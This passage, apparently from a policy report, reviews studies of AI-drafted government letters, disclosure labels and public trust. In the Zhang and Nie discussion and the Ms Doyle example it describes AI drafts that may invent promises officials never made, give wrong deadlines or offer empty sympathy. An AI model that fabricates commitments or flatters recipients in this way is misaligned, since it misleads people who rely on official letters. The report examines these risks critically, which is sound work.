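Some of the paper's statistics are less reliable than its table of results. For replies to requests, the paper reports a rise in clarity from 3.89 to 3.91 and calls it highly significant (p < 0.001). Only about a fifth of the ratings are in that group, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. The text also gives the gain in satisfaction as 0.338, while the table gives 0.280. The gains for the five types of message lie between 0.21 and 0.33, so the overall gain must be the lower number.

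Nearly three quarters of the 220 raters were 35 or younger, only two were over 55, and almost nine in ten had a degree. An office that mostly writes to pensioners can't assume its readers would react the same way. Zhang and Nie add that China's relatively formal style of official correspondence may affect the size of the gains, and that the raters were judging replies to somebody else's letter.

A more serious problem is that the model might have added promises that no official had made. Its instructions were to give reassurance "where appropriate" by outlining the steps officials were taking or by setting clear expectations. If the original reply to a complaint about a broken drain didn't mention any steps, any that GPT-4o outlined would have been invented. It may have kept to steps already in the replies, but Zhang and Nie don't report checking the rewrites against the originals. Some of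 the gain in trust could therefore have come from invented promises. Raters would have had no reason to object, since a reply promising a visit from an inspection team within three days is more satisfying than one saying the department has noted the problem.

In the second half of the study, officials were the recipients. GPT-4o rewrote citizens' messages, and 214 civil servants rated them. They found the rewritten messages much politer (a gain of 0.519) and somewhat clearer and easier to answer. Ratings of how urgent the problems seemed and how much empathy they needed fell slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The researchers had expected the softer language to lower both. Citizens increasingly do this rewriting themselves, and the mayor of Bellingham, Washington, says some "forget to remove the prompt" (Sanford, 2025, *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government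 work*).

### Wording, editing and the belief that someone cared

Recipients may rate a reply highly because it is well worded, because a human improved the draft, or because they believe a person put effort into it. Most of the experiments do not separate these reasons.

Zhang and Nie come closest to isolating the effect of wording. Officials had already decided what to tell the citizen, and the model was supposed to change only how the reply was phrased. Better wording alone produced the gain of about 0.07, apart from any effect of reassurance the model invented. No human edited the rewrites afterwards, so human oversight did not contribute to the gain.

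GPT-3's drafts scored 0.62 unedited and 0.69 when participants could edit them, which puts the effect of human editing at 0.07. But participants sent 26% of the drafts in the second group unchanged. If those scored the same as other unedited drafts, the ones people did change must have averaged about 0.71, and the effect of editing would be about 0.09. That figure is more of an upper estimate, because participants presumably left the better drafts alone, and a few asked for more than one draft and could choose between them.

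Even if editing does raise ratings, that is weak evidence of review, because an editor can write a friendlier opening line without checking the facts. The gain may also be smaller now, because GPT-3 often wrote clumsy or generic sentences for a person to fix, and current models write far fewer. The same experiment today might find that citizens rate edited and unedited letters equally, even if reviewers corrected every wrong deadline.

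None of these experiments told readers that a human had read their letter or approved the reply, so none measured how believing this affects their ratings. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a study from outside government, shows how researchers can measure this kind of effect. It asked people for their impressions of "Alex", who had sent them a message. It told some that Alex had written the message without a chatbot, some that a chatbot had generated all of it, and some that they couldn't know whether Alex had used one. The study concludes that people form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is now widespread. If the same is true of official letters, unlabelled AI drafts score higher partly because readers assume that someone took care over them, which may not be the case.

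### A mother's letter in Arizona

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an office randomly assigns real correspondents to receive either AI-assisted or ordinary replies, then asks both groups what they thought. There are individual cases, and one shows unusually well how recipients' beliefs affect their judgment.

Arizona Agenda's *WaltGPT* describes Representative Walt Blackman's reply to Lindsey Toussaint, who has a six-year-old son with autism and had written to her state lawmakers about funding for disability services. The reply mentioned details from her message. She thanked him for being the first to answer and for "taking the time to actually read my message", and said this had revived a spark of hope in politicians.

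Reporters then told her that ChatGPT had written it, and she was livid. She had planned her message carefully while working two jobs and managing her son's therapies. "I'd rather you just not respond at all," she said.

Her tone changed again when the reporters mentioned that Blackman has a traumatic brain injury from his military service. He later told them that he has software read every email aloud, often researches the issue and talks to staff, puts his notes into ChatGPT, and edits the result before sending it. If that is accurate, he had taken in her message and probably spent longer on it than most of his colleagues would have.

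Toussaint's opinion of the reply went from delighted to furious to fairly sympathetic as her idea of how it was written changed, though the wording stayed the same. Arizona Agenda reports that she objected mainly to the thought that he hadn't read her message or given it his own time. She had taken the personal details as proof that he had. This was a sensible inference before language models, because nobody could mention someone's son in a reply without having read about him. A model can now mention the son without any person having seen the email.

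One constituent's anger doesn't show how common such reactions are, and few people learn from a reporter how an office wrote their letter. But Toussaint's case suggests that the experiments' scores for unlabelled replies depend on readers not finding out, which is harder to guarantee now than in GPT-3's time. Blackman's use of ChatGPT was obvious enough to become a joke at the Arizona Capitol. As more people learn to recognise AI prose, or think they can, an office can't assume that an unlabelled letter will pass as its own work.

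For now, most recipients probably don't know when a reply was drafted with AI. Sanford obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from Washington cities through public records requests and found no disclosure of AI use in the documents reviewed. An older resident of Bellingham had emailed the city because he couldn't afford his utilities, and an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response". ChatGPT wrote a reply that thanked him for explaining his concerns so thoughtfully and added, "I hear your frustration."

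Nobody recorded what the resident thought of the reply. People in an experiment might well have rated it highly for feeling heard, because it shows the kind of sympathy that GPT-4o added to the Chinese replies. But he had written because he couldn't pay a bill, and a less sympathetic letter that told him about a discount or a payment plan would have been more useful. A sympathetic letter can score well on feeling heard even if it offers no help.

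### Readers can't rate what they can't see

The ratings also don't measure accuracy. Raters in the Dispatch study and in China saw a citizen's letter and a reply, but had no case file, rules or knowledge of what the office could or would do. If a reply stated that the legislator had co-sponsored a bill, it sounded helpful whether or not the bill existed. Fu and colleagues asked only whether replies were "helpful and reasonable", so the unedited GPT-3 drafts that scored 0.62 may have contained fabrications that didn't lower their score.

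This was less of a problem for the letters in the study than it would be in a benefits office. Fu and colleagues chose open letters on broad subjects that several people had sent, avoided openly polarising topics, and included no letters where a reply could give the wrong deadline. For such letters, how helpful a stranger finds the reply is a fairly reasonable measure, but it is a poor one for Mr Hale, who needs the right deadline.

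The opposite bias lowers the ratings of boilerplate. Raters gave 0.24 to a standard text that thanks people for their views and promises to bear them in mind. Such a text is useless to most recipients, but somebody has usually checked it, and it contains so little information that it is unlikely to mislead anyone. Replacing it with fluent individual answers gives an office many more chances both to help and to make mistakes, but the ratings reflect only the helpfulness.

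Correcting a draft could even lower its score. The AI draft to Ms Doyle was sympathetic, gave an appeal deadline that was too late and promised help with her landlord. A reader without the file would probably like it. The reviewer's version has to refuse her plainly, give the earlier deadline and drop the promise. If the office asked a thousand people which letter was more helpful and sent the winner, it might well send the AI draft, and Ms Doyle could lose her chance to appeal by relying on the wrong deadline.

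## Does disclosing AI use lower trust, and does human review restore it?

Most of the readers who rated AI-assisted replies so highly didn't know that AI had helped write them. In the Dispatch study, a label disclosing AI use lowered the scores only slightly, but those scores measured how helpful readers found the replies. Experiments that measure trust in the sender often find a clearer loss, and senders still seem to lose trust when they add that a human reviewed the text.

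### Why people trust the sender less

The broadest evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 experiments on trust in people such as professors, analysts and job applicants. Those who disclosed that they had used AI lost trust every time. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with the grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. The loss was smaller among people who like technology, but it didn't disappear.

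In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) propose an explanation. Suppose Ms Doyle's refusal had ended with the line "This letter was drafted using ChatGPT". The letter would seem less typical to her, because offices don't normally write this way, and that would make her think harder about the sender. She might doubt that the official had put any work into her case (commitment), or that the sympathy in the letter was anyone's own (authenticity). Both doubts would make her less willing to rely on the office. Schilke and Reimann treat typicality, commitment and authenticity as judgements of legitimacy, by which they mean whether someone's conduct fits social norms. This is a looser meaning of legitimacy than the belief that a public body acts rightfully.

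In one experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a notice in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it using ChatGPT, and the other half saw only a spinning "loading" wheel. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a drop of just under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46, p = 0.03). Because the sample was small, the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice that size. A second experiment with the same design found the same pattern.

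The director also seemed less typical, committed and authentic when he disclosed using ChatGPT, and these ratings statistically accounted for the lost trust. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that the experiment can't confirm the order in which people formed these judgments, because it measured the three impressions without varying them separately. People could equally have decided that the director was lazy and then called his methods unusual.

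Their other evidence for the explanation is weaker than it looks. They asked 130 people about an acquaintance in human resources who uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, and the 76 who objected explained how this violated three kinds of legitimacy. As predicted, the answers about moral legitimacy were mostly about authenticity, but the question had defined moral legitimacy as doing what is right and "sincere", which was likely to prompt answers about sincerity. The other 54 people did not object.

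If the explanation is right, the loss of trust should shrink as AI drafting becomes normal, because people will no longer find the label odd. This may happen later for refusal letters than for most others, since people care more about who made the effort when the news is bad. That is a guess, because the experiment used only one letter.

### Health messages and campaign chatbots

For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 US adults four real Instagram posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, on subjects such as hearing loss and the safe use of antibiotics. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used AI to make the posts. Participants were divided into five groups that differed only in what they were told about AI. One group was told nothing, and another was told that the CDC had not used it. Two more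 groups saw "This message was edited by AI" or "This message was generated by AI". The last group was told only afterwards, in a supposed news report, that the CDC had been using AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it.

A label disclosing AI use lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Messages with the softer label "edited" were no more credible than those labeled "generated".

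Disclosing AI use may have lowered trust in the CDC mainly when people learned of it late. The paper's results section reports that disclosure lowered the agency's trustworthiness by 0.18, while its discussion says that early disclosure had no effect on trust in the agency. Both can be true if the 0.18 is an average over all three groups that heard about AI, including the one that heard late. The late group rated the CDC 0.50 lower than the groups that knew from the start. If so, and if the groups were of equal size, early disclosure lowered trust by about 0.01 and late disclosure by about 0.51.

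Long and colleagues also found that people who saw a label had 17% lower odds of correctly answering questions about the messages. They report this as people knowing 17% less of what the messages said, which overstates the effect, because their coefficient of −0.19 comes from a logistic regression. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly on average, and at that level the label would reduce the share to about 76%. A drop of three percentage points still matters if the fact someone misses is a deadline.

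Political campaigns lose more trust when they use AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK. Each person named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to discuss it with them. The study varied whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade them. The table shows how ratings for the chatbot differed from those for the human campaigner on seven-point scales.

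| Outcome | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Expected positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Feeling that it threatens one's freedom of opinion | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation behind it | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |

All these differences are statistically significant except those in the last row. Using a chatbot damaged the organisation's standing more than openly trying to change people's minds did (0.38 in the US and 0.40 in the UK). People were still just as willing to take part, so an organisation that only counted conversations would not notice the damage.

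These figures probably overstate how much trust a benefits office would lose by labelling a letter as AI-drafted. The chatbot replaced the human entirely, and the campaign contacted people who hadn't asked to hear from it and who disagreed with it on an issue they cared about. Ms Doyle, by contrast, wrote to the office first and wants an answer.

Neither experiment can show whether better writing would make up for the label, because people in every group saw the same message or read about the same campaign. An office that adopts AI drafting changes both the text and the label. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports*, a preregistered experiment published in 2025, was designed with this problem in mind. It examined both who had actually written a government report about possible futures and who its 307 participants thought had written it, and measured how convincing they found the report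 and how willing they were to read it. For letters, the nearest equivalent is still Dispatch, where the edited drafts did better than the unaided human replies even when labeled.

### Less trusted, equally persuasive

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers treat a text with more caution when they know AI wrote it, as supporters of labels often hope. Each of the 1,601 Americans in the study read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

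The messages raised support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the confidence interval rules out a difference of much more than two points either way. Readers believed the label, but it didn't affect how accurate they thought the message was. Older readers, however, reacted less favourably to a message attributed to AI than to the same message attributed to a human expert.

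This is consistent with the evidence on trust because the studies asked people to judge different things. Readers can weigh the reasons given in an argument for paying athletes, whoever wrote it. Trust in a sender depends on things readers can't see, such as whether anyone took care. This experiment also had no sender who could disappoint readers, since nobody expected an AI model to put in the effort that people expect from a managing director or a caseworker.

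For *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) had 547 people read a work email or a social media post in which "JT" argued for remote working. Readers found JT less trustworthy on average when JT had used AI to help refine the text than when JT had written it alone. But they weren't significantly less likely to use the information to form their own opinion.

The effect of a label on a sentence like "Please report your earnings within 30 days" is harder to predict. Mr Hale can't weigh the reasons for a deadline, so whether he believes it depends more on trust than his view of student athletes would. But he has no better source, and he may well follow the letter while thinking less of the office that sent it. No experiment here tested this kind of instruction, so for now an office shouldn't count on a label to make people double-check its dates.

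### Does it help to say that a human checked it?

An office that wants to disclose AI use and keep people's trust is likely to consider saying that a human was involved. Possible labels differ in what human role, if any, they describe. "AI-written" mentions no human. "AI-assisted" usually suggests that a person wrote the text and used AI to improve it. Of these labels, only "AI-drafted, checked by Priya Nair, caseworker" describes substantive review of an AI draft, where the model writes first and a named official answers for the result.

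Sahebi and colleagues compared "AI-assisted" text with text that JT wrote alone and text that AI wrote "without any assistance or oversight by JT". They scored JT's trustworthiness out of seven, and JT did fairly well when the text was "AI-assisted".

| What readers learned about the author | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT, with AI to refine the text | 5.38 | 4.80 |
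| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the email, JT's involvement recovered about 90% of the trust lost when AI wrote alone, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. In the social media post, it recovered less than half. People may accept AI help more readily in writing for work than in a personal opinion, which would benefit government offices.

But JT had partly written the email, and it stated JT's own opinion, which is different from an official approving a model's draft. Shared authorship also confused more readers. About 18% of those told that JT had partly written the email couldn't correctly say who had written it, compared with 4% of those told that JT had written it alone. A short disclosure note at the foot of a letter would probably confuse at least as many.

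Telling people that a human reviewed AI output may not restore their trust. Ober reports that Schilke and Reimann tried gentler disclosures in their 2025 experiments, including one that said a human had reviewed the AI's output, but trust still fell. In a medical study by Shekar and colleagues, whose abstract Glessmer (2025) quotes, people trusted answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the label "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly improve their evaluations.

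The reported fall in trust is relative to saying nothing about AI use, so it shows only that mentioning human review doesn't fully restore the trust lost through disclosure. Mentioning review may still help an office that has to disclose anyway, but the reported results don't settle whether people trust "AI drafted this letter and an official checked it" more than "AI drafted this letter".

Explaining AI's role more fully may prevent the loss of trust. Long and colleagues describe research by Altay and Gilardi in which labeling news headlines "AI-generated" lowered trust, largely because readers assumed that AI had done everything. The negative effect disappeared when the researchers explained that AI had played only a limited part, such as improving clarity. In the CDC experiment, changing "generated" to "edited" evidently didn't explain enough. A letter, unlike many social media posts,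 has room for a full sentence of explanation.

Research on public services has mostly focused on decisions. Naomi Aoki's *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"*, an online experiment published in 2021, most directly tested whether assuring people of human involvement affects their trust. According to the University of Tokyo's 2020 announcement of the paper, Aoki proposed that people's trust in an AI system used in public services depends on this assurance. The title shows that Aoki considers it important. But the proposal concerns trust in the system, and someone might trust a drafting tool more because officials supervise it while trusting the officials less for using it.

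Later experiments by Aoki and colleagues, also described by the University of Tokyo, came closer to the situation of someone like Ms Doyle. In December 2022 they asked senior officers of Japanese companies to imagine that an algorithm had led a public authority to refuse them a grant or inspect their taxes. They varied the explanation, partly because only some explanations give the impression that people monitor and correct the system. The EU budget experiment also suggests that human involvement helps, since perceived input legitimacy fell less when politicians shared the decision. In all these experiments, though, the machine helped make the decision. When a model only drafts the letter, a human has already decided, but the recipient may not realise this unless the letter makes it clear.

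Few of the possible comparisons have involved letters or emails at all.

| What the recipient learns | Tests on letters or emails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | Dismissal notice (Schilke and Reimann), work email (Sahebi and colleagues) | Less trust in the sender |
| AI helped a person write it | Work email (Sahebi and colleagues), legislators' replies (Dispatch) | No clear loss of trust in the email, slightly lower helpfulness ratings in Dispatch |
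| AI drafted it and a named official checked it | Apparently none on an official letter | Unknown |

The empty row is for the wording most offices would want to use. Schilke and Reimann suggest that senders could limit the damage by signalling effort and showing "human ownership" of the text, but they haven't tested either. Their explanation implies that the details matter. Ms Doyle learns very little about effort from "Reviewed by a human". She would have a reason to think somebody took trouble over her case if the letter included "I have read your letter about your mother's savings and checked it against rule 12", with a name and a phone number.

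### The case for saying nothing

Participants in the study by Sahebi and colleagues rated the importance of disclosing that AI helped write a text at an average of 5.40 out of 7, but they trusted JT less after learning about the AI. The researchers call this a disclosure paradox.

Participants didn't expect a disclosure to lower their opinion of a text. When the researchers asked how it would affect their view, the average answer was 4.17, where 4 meant no effect and higher numbers meant a more positive view. The difference from 4 is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction from how participants actually reacted. An office that surveys citizens before introducing a label will probably hear that they want one and that it won't bother them, but only the first answer is reliable.

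Senders who don't disclose AI use rarely arouse suspicion. *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, the study of messages from "Alex", reports two experiments with 647 and 654 US adults, according to Dolan (2026) in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*. Participants who were told nothing about how a message was written judged its sender as favourably as those who knew that a human had written it. Suspicion had not grown by the second experiment, seven months after the first. Even participants who often send AI-written messages themselves were no more likely to suspect others of doing so.

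Some readers suspect AI when asked who wrote a message. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of readers who saw no label thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a human had, and the rest were unsure. Being asked made them consider the possibility, and an impersonal policy argument may sound more machine-written than a thank-you note does. An unlabelled letter therefore avoids suspicion only as long as nobody raises the subject, and a newspaper story about the office would raise it for everyone.

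On these results, an office concerned only with its next letter would do better not to disclose its use of AI. Offices that are honest about using it lose trust relative to those that don't disclose. Schilke and Reimann conclude that a government that makes disclosure compulsory must also enforce it, or those who comply will be at a disadvantage.

Under the EU's labelling duty, a ministry does not have to label AI-drafted web pages that it has checked and takes responsibility for. If most ministries leave such pages unlabelled, citizens could reasonably come to read a label as a sign that nobody checked the page.

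However, an office sends many letters. Suppose it sends 10,000 AI-assisted replies a month without disclosing the AI use, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it, perhaps through a leftover prompt or a recipient who knows a journalist. The chance that at least one does so within the month is about 63%. One exposed letter then casts doubt on all the others, including those an official wrote without help. Ober quotes Schilke as calling exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned", and in the CDC experiment it lowered trust far more than early disclosure did.

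### Elsbury and the tax authority's letters

A dispute in the UK shows what can happen when recipients suspect AI use and the office won't answer their questions. HMRC, the tax authority, gives tax relief to companies that spend money on research and development. Thomas Elsbury, whose business specialises in the relief, suspected that a chatbot had written letters he saw from HMRC. They had American spellings and em dashes, and some were convincingly written but didn't match the facts of the claim. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request asking how the team that checks these claims used language models and what guidelines it had on human oversight.

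HMRC replied that it held the information but would not release it, and said the same after an internal review. It then refused to confirm or deny that it held the information, arguing that either answer could help fraudsters. The Information Commissioner, who regulates such requests, accepted this. Elsbury appealed. In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, the First-tier Tribunal compared HMRC's change of position to "trying to force the genie back in its bottle" and ruled in his favour in August 2025.

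The tribunal was mainly concerned with how the refusal to answer affected trust. It found Elsbury's argument "compelling" that the refusal reinforced the belief that officers were using AI, perhaps without permission, and so discouraged honest companies from claiming. He described small businesses that had repaid £5,000 to £10,000 of relief, with interest, to avoid the time and cost of dealing with letters that seemed to be written by AI. The unit that wrote to small companies used a shared email address and put no official's name or contact details on its letters, so a company that received a baffling letter had no named official to ask whether a human had read its claim.

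The case is weaker evidence about AI. The tribunal found, on the balance of probabilities, that letters from HMRC indicated the use of AI, but the Commissioner did not attend the hearing and nobody challenged Elsbury's account. American spellings can come from a word processor's settings, and many people use em dashes. Letters that don't fit the facts are a more serious sign, but mainly of poor checking, which can happen without AI. The effect on claims is also uncertain. Elsbury said that HMRC had raised the share of claims it challenged from between 2% and 5% to around 20%, and that increase alone could put companies off claiming.

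The tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it held the information, but didn't establish who had used AI or for what. Yet *AI in HMRC* (Shirley, 2025), an article for the accountancy firm Crowe, states that the tribunal "revealed" that HMRC had been using AI to assess and reject claims. After nearly two years without a clear answer, a professional adviser was presenting the suspicion to clients as fact.

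HMRC then answered that the team did not use generative AI, which was "not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters", according to Scottish Financial News' *HMRC accused of ‘cover-up’ over staff’s unauthorised use of AI*. But unnamed sources told the Financial Times that individual caseworkers had used AI tools anyway and that HMRC had disciplined "a number of people" for it. Elsbury called HMRC's answer "smoke and mirrors". HMRC maintains its denial and says that humans open, manage and decide its enquiries.

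The case undermines the assumption that staying silent about AI use does no harm until someone proves that AI was used. Suspicion alone damaged trust, and by the time HMRC gave a clear answer, some of the people it most needed to convince no longer believed what it said. The case can't show whether disclosure would have worked better, because nobody knows how the same companies would have reacted to a label, and many already resented the enquiries.

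### What a false assurance would do

Richard Lewis of the claims company Pronovotech, a critic of HMRC, had a 2024 letter in which HMRC said, "We do not use artificial intelligence to prepare our correspondence". If the unnamed sources are right about the caseworkers, that statement was untrue for some letters, though whoever wrote it may have believed it. A head office knows which tools it has approved but not necessarily which ones its officials use, so it can easily be wrong when it gives an assurance about every letter it sends.

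A claim that an official checked a particular letter can mislead in a similar way. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts a month, reviewers who caught 30% of the errors let 350 wrong letters through. If the office added "An official has checked this letter" to every AI-assisted reply, all 350 would carry that assurance. The sentence would be literally true even if someone had only glanced at the letter and approved it, but it would seriously mislead Mr Hale, who would take it to mean that an official had looked up his deadline.

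People would probably believe a false assurance that a human had reviewed a letter. In the CDC experiment, a statement that no AI had been involved did not lower the messages' credibility, so readers didn't treat the denial as suspicious. If an assurance of review has any effect, it makes recipients more willing to rely on the letter, whether or not anyone reviewed it. A recipient who might otherwise have phoned to confirm a date would have less reason to call, and could lose a payment because of an error that the call would have caught.

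No experiment described here has measured what happens when people discover that an assurance of human review was false. In the CDC experiment, the late group learned that the agency had kept quiet about using AI, and trust fell by about half a point. People would probably judge an office more harshly for claiming a check it never made, because it would have told them something untrue.

The damage could spread to offices that do check their letters. "Checked by a human" is easy to add to a template, and if careless offices use it, recipients will learn that it means nothing. A more specific statement, such as "I checked the appeal date against the decision of 3 March", is harder to fake at scale. It commits a named person to a claim that Ms Doyle, a manager or an ombudsman can verify later, provided the office keeps a record of the check. An office that can't truthfully include such a statement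 would do better to fix its review process before telling recipients that letters are reviewed.

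## Does AI-drafted correspondence make government more legitimate, or only seem so?

If an official checks the letter to Ms Doyle and tells her so, and she believes it, she may think better of that official and still feel that the government runs her life without listening to her. The GovLab reported that AI replies can earn a legislator more trust than boilerplate does. But perceived legitimacy is the belief that the whole institution has the right to decide, and a rating of one reply is weak evidence of that belief.

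### More trust, less control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports the best experiment on AI and trust in government as a whole. It starts from principal-agent theory, which deals with what can go wrong when one party hands a task to another that it can't fully supervise. Here, the public hands work to AI. People may be unable to tell how the system reaches its results. The state may be unable to take the work back once the staff who knew how to do it have gone. Someone who gets a wrong decision may have no real way to challenge it.

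The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK. Each participant read three short descriptions of how their country handles tax returns, welfare claims and bail. In some descriptions, officials did the work. In others, AI did the work or assessed each case first. These descriptions mentioned benefits such as speed and consistency, and most also included a paragraph about one of the problems. After each description, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they trusted the government and how far they felt they had lost control over its decisions.

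| Description | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI is used, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| The same, but the state now depends on the AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| The same, but its decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| The same, but nobody knows how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

AI with benefits raised trust by half a point but also made people feel less in control. When they read that the state had come to depend on the AI, trust dropped to half a point below its level with officials, and the sense of lost control grew by 1.29 points. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". Early efficiency gains win support for wider use, which then exposes the problems.

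The gain in trust probably has less to do with AI than it seems. The officials in the descriptions were slow or inconsistent, while the AI was fast and reliable, so participants were comparing a poor service with a good one. One of the two trust questions was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions", and participants had just read that it did. The study didn't include a description of officials who had cleared their backlog, which might have raised trust just as much without any loss of control.

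The results for welfare, the area closest to Ms Doyle's claim, are also weaker than the averages. Trust rose by 0.67 when people read about AI's benefits, and their sense of control fell by only 0.23, which could be chance (p = 0.056). Trust fell by 0.24 when people read about dependence and by 0.20 when they read that decisions were hard to challenge, but neither fall was statistically significant. Trust in the welfare version started lower, at 2.97, so it may have had less room to fall. But all three problems made people feel much less in control, by 1.14 to 1.34 points.

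### From decisions to letters

In every description, AI assessed a tax return, a claim or a defendant. Letters are mentioned only once, as standard rejections with generic reasons. AI has a much smaller role in drafting letters than in assessing cases, so an office can't use these figures to predict how its AI-drafted letters will affect trust and control.

The worry about dependence does apply here. If reviewers have never learned the rules by writing letters themselves, nobody in the office may notice when the tool starts misstating a rule.

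The experiment also offers some evidence that people mind nominal review when they find out about it. In the tax description where decisions are hard to challenge, a human auditor must officially sign every assessment, but after staff cuts there are too many to read and the auditor becomes a "mere rubber stamp". The welfare version is similar. Participants who read these descriptions reacted about as badly as those who read that nobody knew how the AI decided. But the descriptions also included an appeals process that AI handled first, so the experiment can't show how much of the reaction was to the nominal review.

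### The objection that AI replies imitate attention

A warm, fast reply can raise trust even when nobody in the office has understood what the citizen said. This is the most serious objection to judging AI drafting by how recipients feel, because staff who read a letter can do more than answer it. Ms Doyle's reviewer noticed that the refusal itself might be wrong. A caseworker might also notice that she is the fifth person this month to lose help over a relative's savings, and tell whoever writes the rules. A model can draft a reply thanking her for raising the point without anyone noticing the possible error or reporting the pattern.

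Zhang and Nie come close to demonstrating the problem, although they designed their experiment for another purpose. Officials had given each message the same attention whether or not GPT-4o then reworked their reply, yet raters scored the reworked replies higher for making the citizen feel heard. Zhang and Nie had thought it possible that readers would find the rewrites competent but "emotionally hollow", and they took the higher ratings as a sign that AI improves more than politeness. But the ratings show only that readers respond to signs of attention.

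In the survey that Neblo presented to Congress, more than 40% of the people who had not contacted their representatives believed that members don't care about their concerns, and about 35% thought members would not change their minds. A well-written reply might persuade some of these people otherwise, even if no member had cared or reconsidered anything.

It may be harder to create a false impression of influence. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government Mediated through a GenAI Tool* (2026) tested a tool for exploring residents' comments at city council meetings. After using it, 74% of the 72 participants knew their city's rule on public comments, up from 53%. Their belief that commenters can influence the council stayed about the same (3.26 before, 3.25 after). The researchers had expected this, because the tool contained nothing about how the council voted or whether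 a comment had ever affected a decision. To judge whether anyone acts on what they say, people apparently need to see a decision, not just a better presentation of the comments.

### Was the old mail any better?

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that staff have always written letters in legislators' names. This is a good answer to the complaint that the signature is misleading, since few people who know how Congress works expect a senator to have typed the letter. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about attention, because an aide who writes a personal reply has to read the constituent's letter first, and can mention at the next staff meeting that mail about insulin prices has doubled.

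They can also point out, correctly, that boilerplate shows no more attention than an AI draft, so an office that already sends everyone boilerplate would lose little by switching. But Ms Doyle recognises a form letter and knows that she should write again or phone. If the reply mentions her mother, she may conclude that somebody has considered her point and rejected it, and give up. A personal-sounding reply that fails to answer her could therefore leave her worse off than boilerplate would. A correct answer would clearly leave her better off, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

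The best reply is that the time saved could go to difficult cases. On the Department for Education's forecasts, its tool would save 19 minutes on each of 800 queries a month even after a ten-minute check, or about 253 hours a month. That would allow an extra 76 minutes for each of the 200 queries the tool can't handle, enough for an official to phone the school and read the appeal file, which is far more attention than most people who write to a government department get now.

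However, an office does not have to use the time this way. It could clear a backlog or cut posts instead, and measured savings have mostly been smaller than forecast. An office that makes this argument should at least record how many hours its staff spend on difficult cases before and after it adopts the tool.

It should also measure what the attention achieves. Suppose an office receives 10,000 letters a month, and 200 of them lead someone to reconsider a decision. A year after AI drafting begins, recipients are more satisfied. If 300 letters a month now lead someone to reconsider, staff are probably spending the saved time on people who need it. If only 100 do, the office may be listening less even though its replies have improved, or its original decisions may have become more accurate. To find out which, somebody independent would have to read a sample of the incoming letters and count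 how many deserved a second look. For policy, the office could pick 50 letters that report a problem with a rule and ask the policy team which of those problems it had heard about.

### When citizens use AI too

Legislators have long treated mail as a sign of what people care about, because writing a letter takes effort. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could imitate that effort. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

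Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and GPT-3 then wrote new letters based on theirs. A program sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. The researchers compared how often each kind got a reply, reasoning that a busy legislator wouldn't answer an obviously robotic message.

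The reply rate was only 2% lower for the AI letters overall. It was virtually the same on guns and health care. On education the AI letters did slightly better, though that could be chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes they did about 4% worse. The gap would probably be smaller today, because GPT-3 made mistakes that a current model rarely would. For example, one letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, which made at least one legislator suspicious.

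Kreps and Kriner report the gaps in reply rates but not the rates themselves, which makes the size of the gaps hard to judge. A gap of two percentage points would be trivial if offices answered half their mail, but if they answered a tenth of it, the AI letters would have received a fifth fewer replies. A reply also doesn't prove that anyone found the letter convincing, because some offices acknowledge every letter. Offices treated the two kinds of letter much alike, which could mean that the AI letters were credible or that nobody read either kind closely.

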